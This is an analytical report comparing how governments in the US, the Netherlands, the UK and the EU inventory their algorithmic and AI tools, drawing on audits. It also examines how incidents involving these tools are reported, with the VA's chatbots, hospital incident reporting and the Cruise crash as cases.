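New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli's February 2023 audit examined four New York City agencies over the period from January 2019 to November 2022: the police, the Department of Education, the Department of Buildings and the Administration for Children's Services. According to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023), he concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI. None of the four agencies had a formal policy for tracking the purposes or results of its AI tools, and only the children's agency kept detailed records.

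The auditors found several kinds of omission:

- City agencies had reported 23 tools for 2020, but the city published only 16, or 70%. The Department of Probation was among the agencies whose tools the city left out, and the city said it did not need to disclose them.
- The Department of Education had not reported Teach to One 360, which uses AI to create personal lesson plans. The schools' seven entries for 2025 do not include it either, though they may have stopped using it.
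- The Department of Buildings said it used no AI, but it let the private inspectors who check building facades use it. It did not know which tools they used and did not think that overseeing them was its job.

The city may have had good reason to exclude the seven unpublished tools, since the first directory covered only high-priority ones. But its 2020 report has separate columns for tools "identified" and tools "reported", and both total 16, with zeros for the Department of Probation. Readers therefore had no sign that agencies had submitted anything the city did not publish.

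The police told the auditors that a federal laboratory had evaluated their face recognition software, but the auditors found no evidence that the police had reviewed the results or decided how accurate the software needed to be. The city's list would not have revealed this, because the city does not ask agencies for error rates.

DiNapoli's follow-up, published on August 27, 2026, found that the city had only partly carried out each of his three recommendations by April, according to Smart Cities Dive. Agencies still did not report their AI clearly to the technology office or the public, and they still disagreed about what counted as AI. DiNapoli said the city had no complete inventory, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city pointed to the record number of tools in its latest report, which does not address the finding that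 some tools are missing.

In 2025, the City Council tried to add an outside check by passing laws that require a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and handle public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said in July that the budget included six positions for it, but by late August the city had announced nothing more about its work.

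### An empty list and an uneven one

In the latest rounds, four of the 175 California agencies that replied (2%) declared a high-risk system, while 19 of 58 New York agencies (33%) listed an algorithmic tool. Both laws cover tools that assist a decision, but California's law also requires that the tool produce a simplified output and that the decision have a legal or similarly significant effect. New York's technology office counts even a chatbot that answers residents' questions.

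New York also gives its agencies better guidance on borderline cases. It publishes eight examples, four that qualify and four that do not, and explains each one. Under these examples, a score that helps decide who gets a service counts, but a statistical study that only informs an agency's leaders does not.

Because New York's rule is broader, readers have to find the child protection models among translation and captioning tools. California's shorter list contains mostly systems that can seriously affect someone's life. But in 2020 New York disclosed a model for prioritising child protection cases, while California did not list its prison scores until 2026.

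California's error was easier to catch than New York City's. California had reported no systems, so one counterexample was enough to disprove its claim, and CalMatters could find possible counterexamples in public sources. New York City's list of 16 tools looked plausible, and it took state auditors to reveal that city agencies had reported 23.

California's reasons for withdrawing the seven systems are brief, but they give outsiders something specific to challenge. Neither government publishes such reasons for agencies that listed nothing from the start. In New York's 2025 report, 39 agencies, including Buildings and Probation, listed no tools. If each agency had to name the tools it considered and explain why it left them out, auditors could check those decisions without first having to find the tools themselves.

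## Public registers in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires something close to the explanations missing in California and New York. Under the original text, a company that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk category must still register it and summarise its reasons. The Dutch and British public registers are based on government policy rather than a law.

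### The Dutch algorithm register

The Algoritmeregister is a public website on which Dutch national and local bodies describe the algorithms they use. It covers more than AI. The central government's annual report on its operations, *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025*, defines an algorithm as any set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question. Software that applies benefit rules step by step therefore qualifies, even if it was not trained on data. The rule-based detention tool that US Homeland Security left off its inventory would also qualify.

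The Dutch register has four categories. Category A is for AI that is high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Category B is for "impactful" algorithms, which have direct legal consequences for citizens, and C and D cover the rest. No Dutch law requires public bodies to use the register, but the ministries agreed after a motion in parliament to enter all their high-risk AI by the end of 2025.

### The auditor's count of 433 systems

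In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, its first count of the central government's AI. The auditors chose 70 organisations that affect citizens and businesses, including ministries, the police, the tax authority and benefits agencies. Each had to list the AI it was using, was testing or had tested in the past five years, and complete a questionnaire for every system. All 70 replied, though the results count 69 because some ministries answered jointly.

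The organisations reported 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were ongoing experiments and 141 had ended. The status of the other five was unknown. The police had 23 systems in use and UWV, which pays unemployment benefits, had 10, together more than a quarter of the systems in use. Fourteen organisations said they had no experience with AI.

Only 22 of the 433 systems (5%) were in the public register. This figure does not measure the register's completeness, because many of the 433 did not have to be there. Most were experiments or had ended, and the deadlines for high-risk and impactful systems were still more than a year away. The register included at most 18% of the AI systems in use. The exact share is unknown because the Court did not say how many of the 22 were in use.

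A member of parliament later asked why the register listed so few systems, given that the government had set it up in response to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. In a reply published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, the government said that not every AI system has to be registered. This is correct, but the reply does not show how many of the 411 unregistered systems should have been registered.

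The organisations described these 411 systems to the auditors, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap, although it may explain the one at the US Small Business Administration. They had not published the information, either because nobody required them to or because they had not got round to it.

The auditors' total is also self-reported. The auditors contacted organisations that had left questionnaire fields blank, but did not test whether the answers were correct or complete. They excluded military and national security systems and civil servants' own use of tools such as ChatGPT. One organisation warned that suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software, so a public body can acquire it without knowing. Systems that an organisation does not know about would be missing from both the auditors' list and the register, so the true share of systems in the register was probably below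 5%.

### Systems without a risk assessment

The Court also asked whether organisations had documented an assessment of each system's risks. Of the 287 systems in use or under test, 132 (46%) had an assessment and 81 (28%) did not. For the other 74 (26%), the organisations did not know whether one existed. The Court's headline figure, 54% without a demonstrable assessment, combines the last two groups. About a third of the systems that organisations considered high-risk had no assessment.

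Some organisations said that a system was at too early a stage to assess, or that they would assess it when they put it into use. This is reasonable for a trial on old data that affects nobody, but less so if staff act on the results during the trial. Others said that a system used only public information or processed no personal data. But a model that uses public records to choose which businesses to inspect can still repeatedly send inspectors to the wrong ones.

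Organisations that answered "yes" named 24 different kinds of assessment, from a full human rights assessment to quick scans and a business case. Privacy assessments were the most common. A business case could support the same "yes" as a human rights assessment, even though it may show that a tool saves money without considering the people it could harm. The Court did not review the assessments.

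A later evaluation for the interior ministry found that even human rights assessments, the most demanding kind, varied greatly in depth in practice, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a letter from two junior ministers to parliament.

For 42 of the 120 systems in use (35%), organisations also could not say whether the system had met expectations.

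### The incentive to choose a low risk label

The AI Act sorts AI systems into risk categories and imposes more duties on the higher ones. The Court asked organisations which category they expected each system to fall into.

| Expected category | Systems in use or under test | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 155 | None |
| Limited risk | 60 | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
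| High risk | 30 | Strict rules on risk management, data quality, transparency, accuracy and robustness |
| Unknown | 42 | Depends on the category |

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the English summary of its study, concludes that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. US agencies have the same incentive.

Public bodies have an incentive to understate the risk of systems they built themselves, but one comparison in the Court's figures gives no sign that they did so. Under the Act, most duties fall on the provider, generally the organisation that developed the system, so a public body gains most from a low label on its own software. Yet organisations labelled 17 of the 115 systems they had built entirely in-house as high-risk (15%), compared with 13 of the other 172 (8%). The difference may come from the kind of software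 they buy, which probably includes more office tools and security products.

Confusion is easier to demonstrate. Several organisations told the Court that their risk labels were provisional. One had put simple AI and AI with no external effect under minimal risk, and advanced image and text processing under limited risk, and expected some of these labels to change when it did the real classification. Three organisations classified their systems for comparing fingerprints as minimal, limited and high risk respectively, though they could all be right, because the category depends on what a system is for as well as what it does.

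The number of high-risk systems could therefore be well above 30. If all 42 systems of unknown category were high-risk, the total would be 72, even if every other label was correct. Organisations said they were using no AI that the Act bans, but a few admitted in interviews that they were not certain.

In answers to questions about the study, the Dutch government said that each organisation is responsible for classifying its own systems (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024).

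### The Dutch register in 2025 and 2026

The register grew from 675 algorithms on January 1, 2025, to 1,000 by that September, according to *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament from Eddie van Marum, the junior minister responsible. These totals include local government, so they cannot be compared with the Court's count of 433 systems.

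The central government's annual report gives separate figures for the ministries:

| Registered by ministries | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI | 4 | 8 |
| Impactful algorithms | 89 | 160 |

The report's text describes the 8 and the 160 as additions made during 2025, which would bring the totals to 12 and 249, but the table gives them as the totals registered. The table is probably right, because the text also says that the number of impactful algorithms had almost doubled.

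The government says every ministry has finished registering its high-risk AI, for a total of 8 systems. A year earlier, organisations had reported 30 such systems to the Court. The Court's figure covers experiments as well as systems in use, and includes the police and other bodies outside the ministries. Some organisations may also have stopped using a system or reclassified it as lower risk. These reasons could explain the whole difference, but a reader cannot check because neither source names all its systems. An auditor with both lists could find out what happened to each of the 30.

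The deadline for registering impactful algorithms appears to have slipped. In 2024 the Algemene Rekenkamer understood national policy to require registration of all impactful AI by the end of 2025. In July 2026 the government told parliament that by the end of 2026 it would register the algorithms that select people or cases for extra checks, most of which are impactful. Organisations may leave out details that fraudsters could exploit, such as the selection criteria.

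The same letter also requires central government bodies that use personal data to select people automatically for checks to say so in their privacy statements by December 31, 2026. Journalists and other outsiders could then check the register by looking for bodies whose privacy statements mention automated selection but whose register entries do not. The two sources are not independent, since the same organisation writes both, but different staff may write them.

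### Why the Netherlands decided against a legal duty

In January 2025 members of parliament asked the government to consider making registration compulsory by law. Officials advised against it in an internal note to the minister, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025). They argued that a legal duty would slow registration, take a lot of time and money, and require an expensive supervision system. Van Marum accepted the advice and told parliament in September that a legal duty was not appropriate for now.

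The cost of supervision is a weak reason to reject a legal duty, because a voluntary register needs supervision too. Van Marum himself described solid oversight in his letter as essential to complete and correct registration. He proposed instead to turn the government's guidance on algorithms into standards that an independent IT auditor could check. Each public body would then answer to its elected council or other governing board for the auditor's verdict, and a national supervisor could build on that. This could work well if the auditor also looked for algorithms missing from the register.

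The officials' argument about delay is more persuasive. Passing a law takes time, and the register was growing without one. A law could also have encouraged organisations to wait for its final definitions before registering anything.

Van Marum also asked the Auditdienst Rijk, the central government's internal audit service, to test the quality and completeness of the register. According to the annual report, the audit covers matters such as readability, correct risk categories, the number of completed fields and consistency between an organisation's entries. A desk check could cover most of these. The Court's questionnaires would be a good starting point for testing completeness. The July 2026 letter to parliament included no results from the audit.

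The official record is not always reliable, even on simple points such as when the register was launched. The minister's letter dates the launch to early 2022, his officials' note dates it to early 2023, and the annual report dates it to 2024.

### The British transparency standard

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which has existed since 2022, is a standard form on which a public body describes one algorithmic tool. The government publishes the completed records on its website. In February 2024 ministers announced that they would require all central government departments to use the ATRS and intended to extend the requirement to the wider public sector over time, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*.

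Departments started applying the transparency standard in phases from March 2024. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in government blog, explains that each organisation had to map its own tools. The British list therefore depends on the same kind of internal search as the American ones. The UK government set out the detailed rules later, in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (December 2024), which also covers the handling of sensitive information.

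A tool needs a record if it has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect, or if it deals directly with the public. One example is the system the energy department uses to give people the Warm Home Discount, a rebate on their bills, without an application. A tool that summarises documents for officials would not normally need a record. As in the Netherlands, the software does not have to be AI, because the standard also covers statistical models and complex algorithms.

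The British "significant influence" test could exclude some of the same tools as the American "principal basis" test, because a department could argue that a fraud score only helps staff decide which claims to read first. But the British wording covers influence on the whole process, not just the final decision, so a score that helps choose which claims staff examine should count.

The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* currently states that departments "must publish, or show how you plan to publish" a record. A department can therefore comply for a time with only a plan. Unless it publishes the plan, the public cannot tell a tool that is waiting for its record from one that nobody has reported.

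The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, surveyed 87 public bodies for a report published in March 2024. Of these, 32 (about 37%) said they had deployed AI. A year later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the government had published only 33 records as of January 2025. The government has published more since then.

The two figures suggest that departments were slow to publish, but they cannot show how many records were missing. The survey included AI that staff use internally, which may not need a record. The published records also include tools from bodies with no duty to report, such as Camden Council's system for finding tenants who are falling behind on rent. The 32 bodies should have published 32 records if each had one tool covered by the rules, but 96 if each had three. Like the Dutch count, the survey also relied on self-reporting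 by public bodies.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a reply to a freedom of information request, lists only two records from police forces, although England and Wales have 43 territorial forces. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police submitted one for a tool called DARAT, and West Midlands Police submitted the other for an exploratory analysis of sexual convictions. The department explained that the police are operationally independent and do not have to use the standard, although every chief constable has signed a covenant on using AI.

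The public list contains only two police records, which is very little for an area where errors can lead to arrests. The police may have other tools, but the lack of records from the other forces does not show that they are hiding them. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* still describes the standard as recommended for the wider public sector.

### The EU database of high-risk AI

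The AI Act will add an EU-wide database, run by the European Commission. The Act classifies AI as high-risk for certain uses, such as deciding who can receive benefits, choosing job applicants or assessing evidence in criminal cases. The description below follows the text adopted in 2024.

The provider must register itself and its system before putting the system on the market. A public body that wants to use the system must then register too, link its entry to the provider's, and summarise its assessment of the effects on people's fundamental rights. It must not use a system that is not in the database. A Dutch agency that builds its own high-risk system has both sets of duties. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

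This arrangement allows a cross-check that the American inventories lack. If a city registers its use of a benefit fraud model but the company that sold it has not registered the model, the mismatch is visible. But if the company registers and the city does not, the missing entry cannot be detected from the database, because providers do not have to list their customers.

The Act also lets providers classify their own systems. A provider can decide that a system in one of the high-risk areas poses no significant risk, because it does one of the following:

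- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a human review;
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The US Department of Health and Human Services used similar reasoning when it exempted a tool because the tool only extracts data from notices.

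A provider that claims one of these exceptions must document its assessment before selling the system. Under the 2024 text it must also register the system, name the exception and summarise its grounds. Outsiders could therefore see the claim and challenge it, as they can with exemptions in the US inventory. But a provider that believes its system falls outside the high-risk areas does not have to register it, so the database would have no record of the system if the provider were wrong.

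Nobody has to approve the provider's classification of a system in advance. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can investigate later and require the provider to correct it. If the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules, it can be fined.

Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. A police system that identifies suspects from their fingerprints would probably appear there, if its owner classified it as high-risk. The authorities would then know about the system, which the British rules do not guarantee for police systems, but journalists could not compare its entry with what officers do.

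Failing to register can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act lets each country decide whether to fine its own public bodies, and by how much. Providers also have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the authorities.

The AI Act's dates have changed more than its duties. According to the Court of Audit's 2024 timeline, the rules would apply to new high-risk systems from August 2026 and to all high-risk systems used by government from August 2030. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so these dates may no longer apply. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed removing the duty to register exempted systems, so that duty also needs checking against the amended text. In July 2026 the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat still described the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights as forthcoming.

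### Duties, checks and penalties compared

| | Netherlands | United Kingdom | European Union (2024 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement among ministries | Government policy | Law |
| Who registers | Public bodies | Central government; others by choice | Providers, and public bodies that use the systems |
| What they register | Algorithms, with priority for high-risk and impactful ones | Tools that influence public decisions or deal with the public | High-risk AI, and AI that providers have exempted |
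| Who decides what belongs | The public body | The public body | The provider first, then the authorities if they investigate |
| Outside check | Government audit service asked to test the register | Surveys and parliamentary scrutiny | National authorities |
| Fine for a missing entry | None | None | Yes for companies; each country decides for public bodies |

The registers differ in scope, so their entry counts cannot be used to judge which one works best. The Dutch total includes simple rule-based software and local councils' algorithms, while the EU database is for a much narrower group of systems.

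The Dutch figures show that a register can grow quickly without a legal duty to register. The number of impactful algorithms that ministries registered rose by 80% in the year after parliament pressed for plans and deadlines. Parliamentary pressure is a likely cause, since the ministries drew up their schedules in response to parliament's motions. But organisations were also preparing for the AI Act, which would have given them another reason to catalogue their systems.

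Britain offers only limited evidence that a mandate increases reporting. Central departments must publish records but police forces need not, and the police have published almost nothing. However, departments may have more tools that meet the standard's definition, and nobody has counted the tools that the police should list. A better test would compare the same forces before and after a mandate, using contracts to find unreported tools.

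The Dutch and British schemes have no penalties, and the EU's fines are too new to have produced evidence of their effect. California's empty first inventory suggests that a law is not enough if nobody verifies the answers or penalises wrong ones.

The clearest European evidence on whether disclosure depends on who asks comes from the Netherlands, where organisations described 433 systems to an auditor when the public could read descriptions of 22 of them. The auditor's request was broader, covering experiments and discontinued systems, and organisations may have been more willing to disclose unfinished work in private. But the auditor also sent a questionnaire for every system and followed up on blank fields, and every organisation answered. The Dutch government could repeat that exercise each year and publish the results without waiting for a new law.

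## Can self-reporting reveal AI incidents in government?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's output, failure or misuse harms someone or nearly does. Agencies usually have a contract or project file for a system, so they can list it if they look, but an incident may have no record until someone decides to write one.

Suppose the invented fraud model at a benefits agency wrongly flags a claim, and the agency stops the payments. The public will learn about this through self-reporting only if several things happen:

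1. Somebody notices that the decision was wrong. The claimant may think that the agency lost a form, or may give up.
2. Somebody links the mistake to the model. The caseworker may see only that the claim is "under review".
3. Somebody decides that it is an incident and not a routine correction.
4. The office reports it, even though the report may reflect badly on the people who write it.

An agency can have a complete inventory and still report almost no incidents. For example, a complete entry for California's unemployment fraud tool could have omitted the roughly 600,000 legitimate claims that the state paused in 2020.

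### What the US rules ask for

For the 2025 inventory, OMB asked agencies whether they had safeguards such as monitoring, appeals and user feedback, but not what problems these had revealed. The form has no field for incidents, complaints, successful appeals, or errors detected by monitoring. Typical answers are "Yes – Monitoring Established" and "Appeal Precluded by Law", according to AI Analytics. An agency whose monitoring found 400 wrongly flagged claims would give the same answer as one that found none.

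Agencies with working safeguards should already have some of these figures, so OMB could ask for them with little extra work. But raw counts would make careful agencies look worse, because an agency with an easy appeal process will receive more appeals than one that hides the form. To interpret the numbers, readers would also need to know how many decisions the system influenced and how many appeals succeeded.

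OMB's companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to write contracts that let them test and monitor a vendor's product after purchase and that require notice before the vendor adds new AI features. These terms help an agency look for problems itself. An agency that wants the vendor to report failures by a fixed deadline should add that to the contract. A vendor may notice a fault first because it sees the same one at several customers, but it also has a commercial reason not to disclose it.

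### Chatbots in veterans' health care

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has almost half of the government's high-impact entries, lets staff use two general-purpose chatbots with patient information. They are VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician enters patient information and an instruction (a prompt), and can copy the answer into the medical record.

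In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General warned in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The office published the warning before finishing its work because it saw a possible danger to patients. It published its full findings in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

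VA could not measure how much clinicians used the chatbots for patient care, but the inspectors found indirect evidence that the use was common. Over 90 days, almost 11,000 people were active on an internal discussion site about VA GPT. Staff had also shared 135 prompts through an app, and the inspectors classified 79 of them as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. People who share prompts may be unusually keen users, so these figures cannot show what proportion of all chatbot use is clinical.

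To illustrate the danger, the inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical documents. The AI made something up in 1.5% of cases, and 44% of those errors were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. This works out to about 7 major fabrications per 1,000 cases. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. VA's chatbots may be more or less accurate, and clinicians should catch many errors when they read the drafts.

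The inspectors then searched the system that VA staff use to report medical errors and near misses. They found no mention of AI in any report, though the system receives about 180,000 a year. If one report in 10,000 had named AI as a factor, there would be about 18 such reports a year. The result covers the many medical devices with AI that VA uses, as well as chatbots.

This is strong evidence that the reporting system was not identifying AI incidents, but much weaker evidence of how many there were. The reporting form had no AI category, and a patient safety manager may file a report according to what happened to the patient. If a chatbot leaves an allergy out of a note and the patient then receives the wrong drug, the report may describe only a medication error. VA also had no way to identify which records staff had written with AI, so investigators could not go back and check.

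That center had little part in introducing the chatbots. Its AI lead described only one meeting on AI with the health service's digital office. In 2025 the center asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system, to add AI to the list of causes, but nobody had made a formal decision.

### The risk label and the missing reports

VA had not labelled either chatbot high-impact, so OMB's required safeguards, including monitoring, did not apply. VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and said users were responsible for checking the answers. One cited OMB's instruction to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. Their position was reasonable for many uses, because a chatbot that rewords an email does not need the safeguards of a diagnostic tool.

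The inspectors objected that a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chatbot writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record. VA was also testing Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, and had labelled it high-impact. Most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared were for a similar task. The inspectors' argument is stronger for these prompts, because a note poses the same risk to the patient whichever product drafted it.

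VA's health service agreed with two of the inspectors' three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third, which was to define which clinical uses to allow. It gave April 2027 as the target date for all three.

| Gap | VA's response by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI leaders and patient safety staff rarely worked together | Put a patient safety representative on an AI subcommittee |
| No AI category in the reporting system | Plans to add one in a future update with the Defense Health Agency |
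| Staff may not recognise AI as a cause | Plans an education campaign; has added safety information to materials for new AI tools |
| No rules on which clinical uses are allowed | Will write guidance on permitted uses, testing and monitoring |
| No way to identify records written with AI | Promised "transparency mechanisms" but did not specifically commit to tagging records |

The first change was quick because it needed only an appointment. The last gap matters most for measuring incidents. A new category will help staff who already suspect AI was involved, but investigators need a tag on the record to find errors that nobody suspected.

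### Hospital reports checked against patient records

Nobody has measured what share of government AI incidents agencies report. Hospitals are a useful comparison because federal inspectors have checked hospital incident reports against patients' medical records. The best-known of these checks is the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012).

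The inspectors took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008 and screened their records for signs of harm. Doctors reviewed 420 of the cases and found 302 harms from medical care, some temporary and not all preventable. The inspectors then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system had recorded the harm.

Hospitals gave information about 293 of the harms, and their reporting systems had captured 40 of these, or 14%. Serious harms were not reported more often. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 that led to death or permanent disability. The true rate may have been somewhat higher, because hospitals might have lost old reports or been afraid to release them.

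Every hospital had a reporting system, so an inventory of such systems would have looked perfect. The failure was in how staff used them. For each unreported harm, the inspectors asked administrators why staff had probably not reported it:

| What happened | Share of all harms |
|---|---|
| Staff reported the harm | 14% |
| Staff usually report this kind of harm but did not this time | 25% |
| Staff probably did not see it as something to report | 62% |

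The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. If staff had reported every harm of a kind they usually report, the systems would have captured about 39% of harms. Protecting staff from blame might lead them to report some of the 25% that were of this kind but went unreported. It would do little for the 62% that staff didn't think they needed to report, often because they thought reports were only for mistakes or had become used to a common complication.

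Staff seem more likely to report harms when they know which ones to report. None of the hospitals had a list of everything that staff must report, but many trained staff on specific harms such as falls. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 harms related to catheters. An agency could likewise give its staff examples of AI incidents, such as a false match or a summary that leaves out a diagnosis.

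The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, found that hospitals captured 51% of harm events, up from 14% in an earlier study. According to the report, staff often did not consider an event to be harm because hospitals defined harm narrowly. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that the inspectors traced 299 harms among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals may have improved, but part of the rise is because the new study also counted harms that other surveillance systems had captured.

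Less information reaches people outside the hospital. Hospitals must report certain kinds of harm to their state or to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they reported few of the harms they had captured. An earlier study, quoted in *Few adverse events reported to state systems*, found that about 12% of all harms met state reporting requirements but hospitals reported only 1%. The inspectors concluded that hospitals had mostly failed to identify the harms rather than hidden them.

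These rates may be too optimistic for government AI. Trained staff observe hospital patients and record what happens to them, but nobody does this for people whose benefits stop. On the other hand, software can log every output, which could make some errors easier to find than a missed infection.

### Crash reports and the Cruise case

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. It can fine a company that leaves out required information.

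On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then failed to detect that she was underneath it and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to file one report within a day of learning about the crash and another on the tenth day. Both left out the dragging, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its 2024 settlement with the company. Cruise first reported the dragging in an update on November 3, a month after the crash.

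NHTSA did not have to rely on the written reports, because on October 3 Cruise had given it a video of the whole event. Cruise employees had tried to show the video in a meeting that morning, but the part showing the dragging did not play, and they did not mention the dragging. These details come from *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

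Cruise paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also admitted filing a false report, agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, and accepted a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. California's utilities commission fined it another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports, it found four more that needed extra details, all for low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

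The penalties gave Cruise a strong reason to correct its other reports, though they did not prevent the omission. An agency that files an incomplete AI inventory faces no similar penalty. An inspector general can expose the error and recommend changes but cannot fine the agency.

NHTSA loosened the reporting rules in June 2025:

- Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of one day for many of them.
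- They no longer have to send a scheduled update on the tenth day, only new information about certain details.
- They can leave out some minor crashes of driverless cars if they expect the property damage to be $1,000 or less.
- They no longer have to confirm each month that they have nothing to report.

NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* explains that the agency often did not follow up on the one-day reports for several days, and that companies usually contacted it directly about notable crashes, so the longer deadline probably does little harm. Ending the monthly confirmations has a clearer drawback, because NHTSA can no longer use them to tell a company that had no crashes from one that forgot to report.

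Companies can report only the crashes they know about, even under threat of a fine. Driverless cars usually record crashes in detail, but when a car has only driver assistance, which requires a person to stay alert, the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that a company with better data links may report more crashes simply because it detects more. Companies also do not have to report how many miles their cars travel, so the counts are not crash rates.

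Late reports are another problem. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, a letter dated September 25, 2025, NHTSA told Tesla that it had opened an audit of the company's crash reporting. The regulator had found numerous reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes.

Reporting government AI incidents differs from reporting car crashes in two main ways. A crash is visible, often with a damaged car, witnesses and a police report, while a wrong risk score may look like an ordinary decision. NHTSA is also independent of the companies that report to it. Its order doesn't apply to government entities, and no equivalent regulator receives AI incident reports from all federal agencies.

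### The European duty to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a general system for AI incidents. Its 2024 text requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents to the national authorities. A serious incident is one in which the system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
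- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The third category matters most for public bodies, because it could include a benefits model that discriminates unlawfully. The provider must report an incident once it establishes a link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure.

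A public body that uses someone else's system must tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident. Police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data. If a public body built the system itself, it is the provider and has to report its own failure.

The reporting duty covers only high-risk AI, so mislabeling a system can remove the duty, just as VA's labels left its chatbots without required monitoring. Reporting also depends on someone suspecting the system. A city might spend months paying out benefits it had wrongly refused before anyone asked whether the model had discriminated.

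The duty was originally set to start in August 2026, but the 2026 amendments to the Act may have changed that date. The European Commission had proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as benefits and hiring, until as late as December 2027. A delay would in practice also postpone incident reports, since the duty applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

### How 100 incidents become 15

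An invented example shows how losses at each step add up. AI causes 100 incidents at a department in one year. The department has listed 60% of its systems, and those systems cause 60 of the incidents. Staff notice half of the 60, which leaves 30, and report half of those:

> 100 × 60% × 50% × 50% = 15

Readers of the inventory could therefore learn of 15% of the incidents and connect them to a listed system. A perfect inventory would raise that share only to 25%. If staff noticed every harm but nothing else changed, the share would be 30%.

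The hospital study gives rough real-world values for the last two steps. About 39% of harms were of kinds that staff usually reported, and staff reported about 36% of those. With the same 60% of systems listed, only about 8 of the 100 incidents would be visible. This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, because hospital administrators judged after the fact what their staff would normally report.

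Multiplying the percentages works if each one is a share of the incidents left after the previous step. It can give the wrong answer if the percentages come from separate studies of all incidents, because the steps may be related. In each row below, the department lists the systems behind 60 of 100 incidents, staff notice 50 of the 100, and they report half of those they notice.

| How listing and noticing are related | Noticed at listed systems | Noticed at unlisted systems | Listed, noticed and reported |
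|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 15 |
| Offices that list their AI also watch it more closely | 42 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 21 |
| Offices notice more harm from unlisted systems | 18 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 9 |

The second row seems likely in an ordinary office, because a manager who keeps good records probably also checks for errors. The third row could describe an enforcement unit that watches its tools closely but keeps them secret. Anywhere from none to all 25 of the reported incidents could involve listed systems.

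The 60% can also be misleading by itself. If an agency lists 60% of its systems but leaves out the most dangerous ones, the listed systems might cause only 30 of the 100 incidents. The number of visible incidents then falls from 15 to between 7 and 8.

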